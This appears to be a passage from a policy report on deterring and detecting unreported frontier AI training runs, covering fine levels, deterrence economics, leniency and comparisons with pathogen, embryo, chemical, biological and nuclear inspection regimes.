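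Illinois passed its own law in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the fines follow New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that Illinois can charge daily penalties for missed disclosure deadlines.

| Law | Maximum fine | How it applies | Failure to report a training run |
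|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | One ceiling, set by the provider's size | Covered, if the Act applies to the model |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | Per violation | No duty to report runs |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | First violation, then each later one | No duty to report runs |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | First violation, then each later one | No duty to report runs |

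The state fines don't directly cover unreported training runs. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, lists fines for missing documents, misleading statements, skipped audits, unreported safety incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. California's list is similar but omits audits. A fine for violating the framework could apply to an unreported run if the framework promised, for example, to assess every large run before starting it. But the developer writes the framework and can leave that promise out.

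Fining each violation separately doesn't help much either, because the attorney general would have to prove 168 violations to reach $500 million under the New York or Illinois limits. Low limits also give whistleblowers less reason to report where their reward is a share of the fine, since even 30 percent of $1 million is only $300,000.

The EU limit is the only one of the four that grows with the company, but it is still too low when detection is unlikely. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, a provider would need a turnover of about $83 billion for the expected fine, at 3 percent of turnover, to outweigh a $500 million gain. A new company with no revenue would face a fine of at most €15 million.

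### Preventing the run, punishing it or punishing the harm

Fines are one of several ways to control hidden training runs. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) sorts enforcement methods by the kind of sanction, when enforcement happens and who carries it out. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) expands on timing. The state can prevent an act, for example by fencing off a reservoir to stop people from polluting it. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can wait and punish the act only if harm results.

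Preventing unapproved AI training means stopping a developer from getting or using the chips until it has approval. A fine for an unreported run applies whether or not the run causes harm. Making developers pay for damage caused by a released model penalizes them only for the harm, so it doesn't regulate training directly.

Shavell's example shows why penalties imposed only after harm can fail to deter. An act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty for the harm deters only a person with assets of at least 500, because 10 percent of 500 is 50. A fine of 100 that is certain to be imposed for the act itself deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

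The gap between the fine needed to deter a hidden training run and the liability needed to deter it grows when the harm is rarer and larger. Suppose a training run worth $500 million to its developer has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Liability for the damage deters the developer only if it has at least $50 billion to lose. A fine for hiding the run need only be just over $500 million if detection is certain, or $2.5 billion if detection is 20 percent likely. This is a strong argument for acting at the training stage, but only if the authority has some chance of finding the run.

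The developer usually knows more than the state about how dangerous its model is, and Shavell argues that this favors acting later, when harm has provided the evidence. Safety regulators deal with the problem by regulating what they can judge confidently and check easily. They require sprinklers in a hotel but don't usually regulate how much wood it stores in the basement. A duty to report runs above a compute threshold fits this approach, because the authority doesn't have to know which runs are dangerous. To ban runs above a threshold, it would have to make that judgment, usually with less knowledge than the developer has.

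Punishing dangerous acts whether or not they cause harm takes more work than punishing only harm, because most dangerous acts do no damage. Shavell guesses that, for ordinary accidents, punishing acts would multiply the number of cases at least a thousandfold. The extra work matters little for frontier training, where a handful of companies carry out the largest runs.

Shavell calls much of his discussion conjectural, but his account of who should enforce a rule fits training well. Private lawsuits work when victims can easily tell who injured them. A hidden training run has no victim yet, and the public can't enter a data center to check, just as it can't enter a nuclear power plant. A public authority therefore has to look for violations.

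### Where fines stop working

Detection costs money, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. Becker shows that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would therefore be to employ few inspectors and set very large fines. He thinks a similar preference for low spending helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but punished those they convicted harshly. He also notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe.

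A company with $200 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether the fine is $200 million or $2.5 billion, so neither fine would outweigh a $500 million gain from an unreported run. A large corporate group could exploit this limit by having a subsidiary with no revenue do the training run. The law can prevent this by basing the fine on the whole group's revenue, much as California counts affiliates' revenue when it decides which developers are large.

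Some gains may be too large for any fine to offset. If a developer believes that being first to a much more capable model is worth $50 billion, a fine with a 20 percent chance of being collected would have to exceed $250 billion to deter it, which is more than 12 years of turnover for the company in the example. The developer may also expect the model's profits to cover the fine. Some people might hide a run for power or ideology, which no amount of money would offset.

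A fine also doesn't undo the training run, since the developer still has the weights. A large fine could leave the developer with less money to secure them.

Governments are the hardest to deter, because a state that trains a model in secret controls the courts that would have to fine it, and it can reimburse a company that breaks a foreign rule on its behalf. Other countries can withhold chips, restrict trade or end an agreement that the violator values. Like other penalties, these measures deter only if the state thinks it will probably be caught and would lose more than it gains from the model.

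### Whether certainty matters more than size

Under Becker's rule, doubling the probability of punishment changes the average outcome as much as doubling the fine. People with experience of the courts have long believed that probability matters more. Becker quotes the British judge Lord Shawness, who said in 1965 that "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment."

Early data support his view. Becker cites studies by Smigel (1965) and Ehrlich (1967) of seven serious crimes, including murder, robbery and car theft, across American states. States with a higher chance of conviction or heavier punishments had fewer offenses, and the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Becker infers that the offenders liked risk. People who dislike risk would fear a small chance of a huge punishment more than a large chance of a modest one, so raising the punishment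 would deter them more than raising the chance of conviction.

Some of the apparent effect of certainty in these results could come from record-keeping. Becker defines the probability of conviction as convictions divided by offenses. If one state's police record more of the crimes that occur, that state will appear to have both more crime and a lower chance of conviction, even if its criminals face the same risk as elsewhere.

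The studies also concern individuals who committed ordinary crimes, so they are weak evidence about AI companies. A company has lawyers and accountants who can estimate a fine, so the size of the fine should matter more to it than to a car thief. But shareholders pay the fine, and the executive who hid the run may have left by then. Once the fine approaches everything the company owns, raising it further has no effect, but raising the probability of being fined still does.

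For training rules, the case for making detection more certain therefore rests more on the limits to fines than on the crime figures. An authority can raise the probability of detection by giving itself more time. Rahman points out that inspections, staff reports and financial checks are more likely to expose an operation the longer it lasts. Rahman estimates that a run longer than about four and a half months currently makes little sense, because a later run with newer hardware and methods would overtake it. If a treaty slowed AI progress sharply, that limit would rise to about two years.

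In the model of staff reports, a project known to 20 people has about a 4 percent chance of exposure in four and a half months and an 18 percent chance in two years. The smallest fine that deters a $500 million violation would therefore fall from more than $13 billion for the shorter period to about $2.8 billion for the longer one. A violator can shorten the run by using more chips, but a larger operation is easier to find.

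### Halting the run and taking the model or the chips

A fine leaves the developer with its model, so an authority can deter more by also ordering the developer to stop using it. Suppose that $400 million of the $500 million gain would come after the authority discovers the violation. The order and the 3 percent fine of $600 million would together cost the developer $1 billion, which is enough to deter if punishment is at least 50 percent likely, compared with 83 percent for the fine alone.

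Confiscating the chips would add to the penalty. The 33,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP are worth about $1 billion. Losing them would bring the total to $2 billion and lower the required probability to 25 percent. Confiscation also makes the next violation harder, and it works even against a company that spent all its cash on hardware. But chips lose value as they age, and a developer that rents them has none to confiscate. The authority could instead forbid cloud companies to serve that developer. This would also punish the developer's customers, so the ban might cover only training and leave existing products running.

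Officials would have to carry out these orders through courts, cloud companies or people at the data center. Some researchers have proposed chips that would shut off unless the authority periodically renewed their license. Rahman notes that current chips don't have this feature and that engineers can't add it to chips that lack suitable built-in software.

Halting a run comes closest to prevention, but the authority has to learn of the run in time. With 500 people in the model, the chance of a report in the first 50 days of a 100-day run is only about 29 percent, and officials then need time to check the report. The order to halt also has to cover saved copies, since a half-trained AI model may still be useful. An inspector can watch someone delete a copy but can't prove that no others exist.

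An authority that halts a run by mistake harms an honest developer. If 33,000 H100s last four years, each idle day costs about $700,000 in hardware alone. A developer can afford that for a few days, so the authority should be able to order a short pause on reasonable suspicion but should need stronger evidence to extend it.

### Penalties for the people responsible

Executives who don't personally pay the company's fine may still be deterred by a personal one. If a hidden run's success would raise the value of an executive's shares by $20 million, and the chance of being fined were 20 percent, the fine would need to be $100 million, which few executives could pay. Shavell's general advice is to use fines first, because they cost society little, and to add prison only when fines have exhausted a person's wealth. Becker notes that people who could earn more outside prison lose more by being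 sentenced to it, which suggests that a sentence would weigh heavily on well-paid executives.

The United States already enforces its chip rules with prison terms of up to 20 years for people who willfully break export controls, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A similar offense for unreported training runs would be easier to prove if the law required a named executive to sign each declaration, because prosecutors could then show who made the false statement.

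Broad personal liability could backfire, however, because engineers who worked on a hidden run might keep quiet to protect themselves. If that halved each person's yearly chance of reporting, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, the chance of at least one report from 500 people in a given year would fall from 92 to 71 percent. The law should therefore penalize those who ordered or signed for the deception and protect participants who come forward.

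### Leniency for developers who come forward

A developer that has already broken the rule may want to confess but fear the full penalty. An authority can fine developers less for confessing without weakening deterrence, if it sets both fines carefully. In the example with a 20 percent chance of punishment, it could fine a developer $510 million if it confesses and $2.6 billion if it is caught. Hiding would then cost $520 million on average, slightly more than confessing, and both would cost more than the $500 million gain. The authority also avoids the expense of searching for developers that confess, and those developers pay a known fine instead of risking a larger one.

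This can't work with small fines. If fines are capped at $1 million and the chance of being caught is still 20 percent, a developer that hides a run would pay $200,000 on average. It would confess only if confessing cost less than that, and $200,000 is trivial compared with the gain.

A developer that confesses to an unreported training run should get a reduced fine but should not keep the model's weights. Otherwise, it could train in secret, confess, and in effect buy permission for the run by paying the reduced fine. The reduction should be larger for a confession during training, when the authority can still stop the run, and smaller once investigators have started asking questions, because by then the developer has little left to hide.

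Regulators should treat honest mistakes separately. The European Commission allows a 30 percent margin for compute estimates, so a careful developer can discover after training that it crossed the threshold. A fine of billions would then punish companies for checking their own figures. A developer that corrects its declaration promptly should pay little or nothing.

Competition authorities often give full immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. A hidden training run may also involve several companies, such as a developer, a cloud provider and a chip supplier. Offering immunity to the first of them to report would give each a reason to distrust the others, although it would do nothing about a developer that owns its chips and data center and works alone.

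## How research is policed in other fields

A fine for a hidden training run deters a developer only if someone is likely to notice the run. Governments have faced the same problem in other fields where the research itself is dangerous and happens in private, long before anyone sells a product. The table shows how some governments have tried to control such research.

| Field | What the rules watch | Whom they bind | How a breach tends to come to light |
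|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering (United States) | The act of putting engineered genes into an organism, cell or virus | Institutions that take federal money for such research | Reports from colleagues |
| Dangerous pathogens (United States) | Listed germs and toxins, and the people and rooms that handle them | Everyone who holds them | Inspections, missing stock, chance |
| Embryo research (United Kingdom) | Every human embryo outside the body | Everyone | Clinic records and inspections |
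| Chemical weapons | Listed chemicals and the size of the equipment | Member states | Declarations, inspections, insiders |
| Biological weapons | Nothing | Member states | Accidents and defectors |
| Nuclear technology | Nuclear material and, since 1997, some research without it | Member states | Measurements, samples, published papers |

### Genetic engineering: rules that come with the money

In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines for this work.

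Under the NIH Guidelines of April 2024, research begins when someone introduces recombinant or synthetic genetic material into an organism, cell or virus. Scientists know which day they do that, which leaves little room to dispute when a duty begins. Some experiments need approval before that day, while for others the scientist only has to notify the institution's biosafety committee when the work starts. A training-stage requirement for AI could use the start of the large pretraining run in the same way.

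An institution that receives any NIH support for recombinant research must follow the NIH guidelines in all its recombinant research, including projects funded by companies or charities. If it breaks the guidelines, NIH can cut its funding for such research or require it to get approval for every project. A violation in one privately funded experiment can therefore endanger the grants of uninvolved colleagues, which gives them a reason to care how the experiment is run.

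NIH enforces its guidelines on recombinant DNA research by withdrawing funding, so they don't bind companies that take no NIH money. Some of these companies follow them voluntarily. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone who did this research in the city.

NIH relies heavily on people to report breaches. Anyone may do so, and the institution normally investigates itself and sends NIH an account. In 1980 Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the required approval. The story became public within months. He resigned as head of his department and lost some of his NIH funding.

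A similar AI rule would bind university laboratories but miss the leading developers, which pay for training with private money. To reach them, a government would have to attach its conditions to something they need, such as chips.

### Dangerous pathogens: a register with gaps

Since 2003, anyone in the United States who holds certain germs or toxins, including anthrax and the Ebola virus, has had to register with the government. The rule applies to companies whether or not they take public money. Applicants must list the germs or toxins, the work they plan to do, the rooms they will use and everyone who will have access. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, the FBI checks each person's record, and every transfer to another laboratory needs approval.

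The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the register, had 230 registered organizations at the end of 2024, 17 percent of them commercial, and 8,902 people with permission to handle the material. It carried out 196 inspections that year. Laboratories reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, a term that includes accidental exposure of staff. None of the releases made anyone ill. The program referred 14 matters to the FBI but did not suspend or revoke any registration.

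These figures suggest that a government could run a similar system for frontier AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier development, so clearing them individually would be the same kind of job the pathogen program does now, on a larger scale. The program also keeps up with changes in research. In 2024 it approved 677 requests to add or modify a line of work, about three for each organization.

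However, it is slow to admit newcomers. Of the 15 new applications it reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, and it approved one that dated from 2019. If approval for a training run took five years, the requirement would amount to a ban.

The register also depends on people knowing what they have. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) reports that, since 2003, organizations have told the program at least 100 times that they had found germs or toxins they weren't registered to hold. Many had belonged to staff who left without handing over their samples, and some had obsolete names. In 2014, workers found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on NIH's campus. Companies are less likely to forget something as expensive as AI chips, but a census of old chips would still repeat any mistakes in their owners' records.

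People who never intend to register are harder to police. In December 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, local code enforcement officer Jesalyn Harper noticed a green garden hose sticking out of a hole in the wall of a warehouse in Reedley, California. The Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026) reports that inside the supposedly vacant building she found about 1,000 laboratory mice, vials with labels such as "HIV" and "Malaria", and a refrigerator labeled "Ebola". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted at least 20 potentially infectious agents, but nobody ever tested the vials.

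There had been an earlier chance to act. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reports that a customer sued the company over faulty COVID tests, and that a court-ordered inspection of its previous site in Fresno found pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, then moved to Reedley and changed the company's name. He hired people with no experience, including supermarket and childcare workers, who "would not ask any questions". Several testified that they knew the business was doing wrong but feared for their jobs and their safety.

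In 2026 a court convicted Zhu of fraud, distributing substandard medical devices and lying to regulators. Prosecutors did not charge him with running an illegal laboratory, and his lawyer denies that he ran one. Congressman Jim Costa, who represents the area, wants Congress to pass a bill on unlicensed laboratories. His office complains that federal rules cover only a limited list of germs. The list includes Ebola but not HIV or malaria. A laboratory that worked only with unlisted germs and took no federal research money could stay outside both the register and the NIH guidelines.

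An AI developer could use similar tactics, by moving after an inspection, trading under a new name and hiring people who ask few questions. Careful hiring doesn't always keep people quiet, though. Investigators found another suspected laboratory, in a Las Vegas house with ties to Zhu, after a tip from someone who worked there.

### Embryo research: a license for everyone

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a license from a national regulator. Universities, clinics and companies all need a license, whoever pays for the work. A research license covers one project for up to three years.

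No license can allow research on an embryo for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak (an early sign of the body's layout) appears, if that comes sooner. Working without a license can bring two years in prison, and breaking the 14-day limit can bring ten. A scientist can use a calendar and a microscope to check whether an embryo has passed the limit. People know where the limit is and have mostly accepted it, although nobody claims that something terrible happens on day 15, just as nobody has shown that AI becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP.

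The regulator can trace embryos because they usually come from fertility clinics, which must also be licensed and keep records. A secret project would need a clinic to falsify its records or an unlicensed source of eggs. Chip factories' suppliers similarly make it harder to falsify a chip count. Few breaches of the research rules have become public. That may reflect good compliance, but an inspector can't easily tell how long someone kept an embryo months before the visit.

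The best-known breach of embryo rules came to light because the scientist wanted credit. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Academic ambition exposes some forbidden research this way, but a company that secretly trains a model can profit from it without telling anyone how it was made.

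Criminal penalties also deter people whom inspectors would never reach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* informally estimates that banning certain kinds of AI research would cut effort on them to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. The paper calls this estimate speculative, and the embryo rules are weak support for it, since far less money depends on embryo research than on AI research.

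The British law also does not cover some new methods. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos but fall outside the legal definition of an embryo, and in 2024 British researchers published a voluntary code for this work. Compute thresholds similarly miss improvements that developers make to models without larger training runs.

### Chemical weapons: limits on the equipment

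The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows countries to make small amounts of nerve agents and similar chemicals for research, medicine and testing protective equipment. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals.

For larger amounts within that limit, the country has to use a single declared facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 liters, and the vessels larger than five liters may hold no more than 500 liters in total. The country has to declare a new facility at least 180 days before work starts there, and international inspectors visit and can install monitoring instruments. The limits on equipment are useful because inspectors can check them without having to judge an operator's intentions, and even a dishonest operator could not make much quickly with vessels of that size. Limits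 on the bandwidth between groups of AI chips would work similarly.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most restricted chemicals for research or medicine, a ten-thousandth of the national limit, doesn't have to declare it. The negotiators accepted that the smallest work would go unmonitored. This was reasonable for a treaty about armies, since 100 grams is useless on a battlefield, but it offers less protection against a poisoner. A compute threshold for AI also leaves small projects unmonitored, and the right level depends on whether a government fears a rival state or a small group.

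Any member can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no state has ever used this power. A public accusation harms diplomatic relations, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. An AI agreement that relied on such inspections might get very few of them, so routine visits, which involve no accusation, are probably more useful.

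The treaty's lists left out a family of nerve agents called Novichoks, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the work in the early 1990s, but member states added the agents to the lists only in 2019, the year after a Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, England. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so it already banned Novichoks as weapons. But routine declarations and inspections are based on the lists, so unlisted chemicals got little attention.

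### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It created no inspection body and did not require anyone to declare a laboratory. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was expanding its own weapons program when it signed the treaty, even though it was one of the three governments responsible for the treaty's official documents. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization that developed vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat's institutes used this cover to work, alongside secret military laboratories, on germs such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Estimates of the workforce run to tens of thousands.

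In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of more than a million people, and killed more than 60. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US and other governments suspected a leak almost from the start, but foreign investigators could not visit the site, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. The cause remained in dispute for 13 years, until Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. American and Russian scientists then mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

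Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the first detailed account from a senior insider when he defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. The American and British governments pressed the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited several Biopreparat sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described how his colleagues had prepared the sites to mislead the visitors. That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits, but these stopped within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

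This history gives a rough idea of how seldom people inform on a determined state. Suppose 30,000 people worked in the program and one of them gave foreign governments a full account after 16 years. That is one report in 480,000 person-years, or about 0.0002 percent per person per year. The middle value in the earlier model of staff reports was 0.5 percent, which is 2,400 times higher. Most of the staff probably knew only their own part of the work, but even if just one in ten understood the whole, the rate among those who did would be only about 0.002 percent. These figures can't be applied to an American company, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel and faced severe punishment, but they are a reason not to count on insiders if a government is hiding the training run.

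Inspectors would also have struggled because the same equipment can serve peaceful and military purposes. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a magazine about defense and foreign policy, notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. It credits the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe with showing that this overlap makes weapons work hard to identify, and that searching for it exposes the trade secrets of honest companies. The convention still has no inspectorate. Negotiators tried to agree on one in the 1990s but failed in 2001, partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

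### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and it accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors' main task was to check that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still there and in peaceful use. About twice a year they visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, measured the fuel for its research reactors and correctly found it in order. Meanwhile, in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to make material for a bomb.

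After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq focused on secretly enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Its main method used large electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the 1940s but abandoned it as inefficient, so export controls covered little of the equipment. Iraq could also make much of it at home. It built a large plant at Tarmiya, and foreign intelligence services did not recognize its purpose.

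After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in early 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq still denied having a uranium enrichment program. A defector described the equipment, and in June inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying it away. They took photographs while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the program in July. In September another team found nuclear weapon design documents in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces kept the inspectors in a parking lot for four days, trying to get the papers back.

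In 1995 Iraq admitted that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had also started a crash program to turn its declared reactor fuel into a bomb, relying on the months between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Inspections every six months would have found the fuel missing, but possibly too late.

An AI authority could make the same mistake if it checked only the declared jobs in a declared data center.

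### Declaring research that uses no nuclear material

Iraq's program led the IAEA's member states to ask whether a country's declaration was complete as well as accurate. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing inspection agreements. More than 140 countries have brought an additional protocol into force.

The protocol requires a country to declare research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle even if no nuclear material is involved. If the government funds, authorizes or controls the research, the declaration has to include its location. For private research, the government only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if it concerns enrichment, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, or certain kinds of waste. Theoretical and basic scientific research is exempt.

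A country must declare to the IAEA a government laboratory that develops centrifuges for enriching uranium, even if the laboratory has no uranium. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material. The IAEA also reads scientific journals for signs of work that a country has not declared.

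The protocol has helped expose forbidden research. South Korea brought its protocol into force in 2004. While preparing its first declaration, it disclosed that some of its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. That is far too little for a weapon, and a search for factories would not have found it. In Egypt, papers published by the country's own nuclear scientists led the IAEA to experiments the government had failed to report.

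The duty to declare nuclear research is probably the closest precedent for a rule that covers AI experiments as well as large training runs, because it depends on the purpose of the research. Few people have an innocent reason to develop uranium centrifuges, which also makes the inspectors' job easier. But companies and universities all over the world try to make AI training more efficient, and many of their experiments need only a few chips, so a similar declaration for AI would be very long and a missing entry would be hard to notice.

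The protocol has limits even in its own field. Countries can decline to join, and Iran stopped following it in 2006 and again in 2021. In 1993, under the older agreements, North Korea refused the IAEA's demand for a special inspection, and the agency could only refer the matter to the Security Council.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so each side would need to visit some suspicious sites. According to the War on the Rocks article, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

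Some arithmetic shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose the instruments left 20 tremors a year unexplained and inspectors picked among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 15 percent chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 35 percent chance. If five were secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 60 percent with three inspections and 92 percent with seven. Inspectors with good information would do better, but even at the right place they might find no proof.

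Scientists could calculate such probabilities, but they couldn't settle whether 60 percent was enough. The two sides never agreed on a number of visits, because a government that feared cheating wanted more and one that feared espionage wanted fewer. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years.

Any agreement on AI training would need similar numbers, such as how many visits inspectors may make each year, how much of a training run they may repeat and how many false alarms an honest company has to tolerate. Researchers can calculate the chance of detection for each choice. Someone with political authority then has to accept the remaining risk before the agreement starts, because afterward one side or the other will use every doubtful reading to support its position.

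The article applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a threshold in advance. Besides showing each side whether the other was complying, monitoring could reveal how quickly the other country can bring chips into use, where its bottlenecks are and which data centers serve its military. Even a series of bare confirmations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a government could store the data until better AI systems could extract more from it. The article therefore argues that better monitoring can make the espionage problem worse.

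As a remedy, it suggests a design that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else, so that the inspected country can see what was collected and what left the building. It concedes that whether this would work against a state is still conjecture. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They judge that governments can't verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification to require special hardware in the data centers and a jointly checked facility, so the disagreement is largely about whether two rivals could build equipment that both trust.

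### How far chips resemble uranium or germs

Writers on AI often compare chips to nuclear material. The comparison is good in some respects, but a finished model is more like a germ than a metal.

| | Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium | Dangerous pathogens | AI chips | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs large, rare plants | They grow | Needs one of a few factories | Needs a copy of a file |
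| Ordinary uses | Few | Research, diagnosis, vaccines | Very many | Very many |
| Measuring the stock | By weight, with some error | By lists of samples | By exact count | No reliable method |
| Traces left behind | Particles that can last for years | Sometimes genetic traces | Mostly records | Mostly records |
| A small loss | A fraction of a bomb | Possibly an outbreak | A little computing capacity | The whole capability |

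Chips are like nuclear material in that few plants can produce them, they don't multiply, and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. But according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because only its chips and data centers have much physical presence.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in one respect: they have serial numbers, so an auditor can count them exactly. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could be off by as much as 80 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. But the auditor also has to know what the chips computed, and that measurement is inexact too. In the earlier ledger, a 10 percent gap was enough to hide a run above the EU threshold.

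A bigger difference is that AI chips have many ordinary uses. Very few companies need weapons-grade uranium, so a regulator can treat almost any new buyer as suspicious. Millions of AI chips run chatbots, recommend videos or help scientists, and the same chips can train a forbidden model. The War on the Rocks article places large AI clusters between missile silos and fermenters. A cluster is about as conspicuous as a silo, which satellites can find, but a silo has only one purpose, while a cluster's use is as ambiguous as a fermenter's.

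A late inspection also reveals less about computation than about uranium enrichment. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth years later, and they have used these particles to contradict official accounts. The heat from computation disperses, and the operator controls the records.

Governments may also have less incentive to cooperate on AI. The Cold War agreements rested partly on each side's ability to destroy the other, which meant that neither expected a small advantage to win a war. If a government believed that a lead in AI would be permanent, it would have little reason to accept inspections that slowed it down, however good the monitoring equipment was.

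The resemblance to nuclear material ends once a model has been trained. Each bomb needs its own uranium, but anyone with access to a 400-gigabyte model can copy it in less than an hour over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second.

The rules for pathogens are a better guide to protecting finished weights. They specify who has access and in which rooms, require approval before any transfer and make laboratories report losses immediately. But a copied model, unlike a stolen vial, is still in place after the theft, so its owner may have nothing to report.
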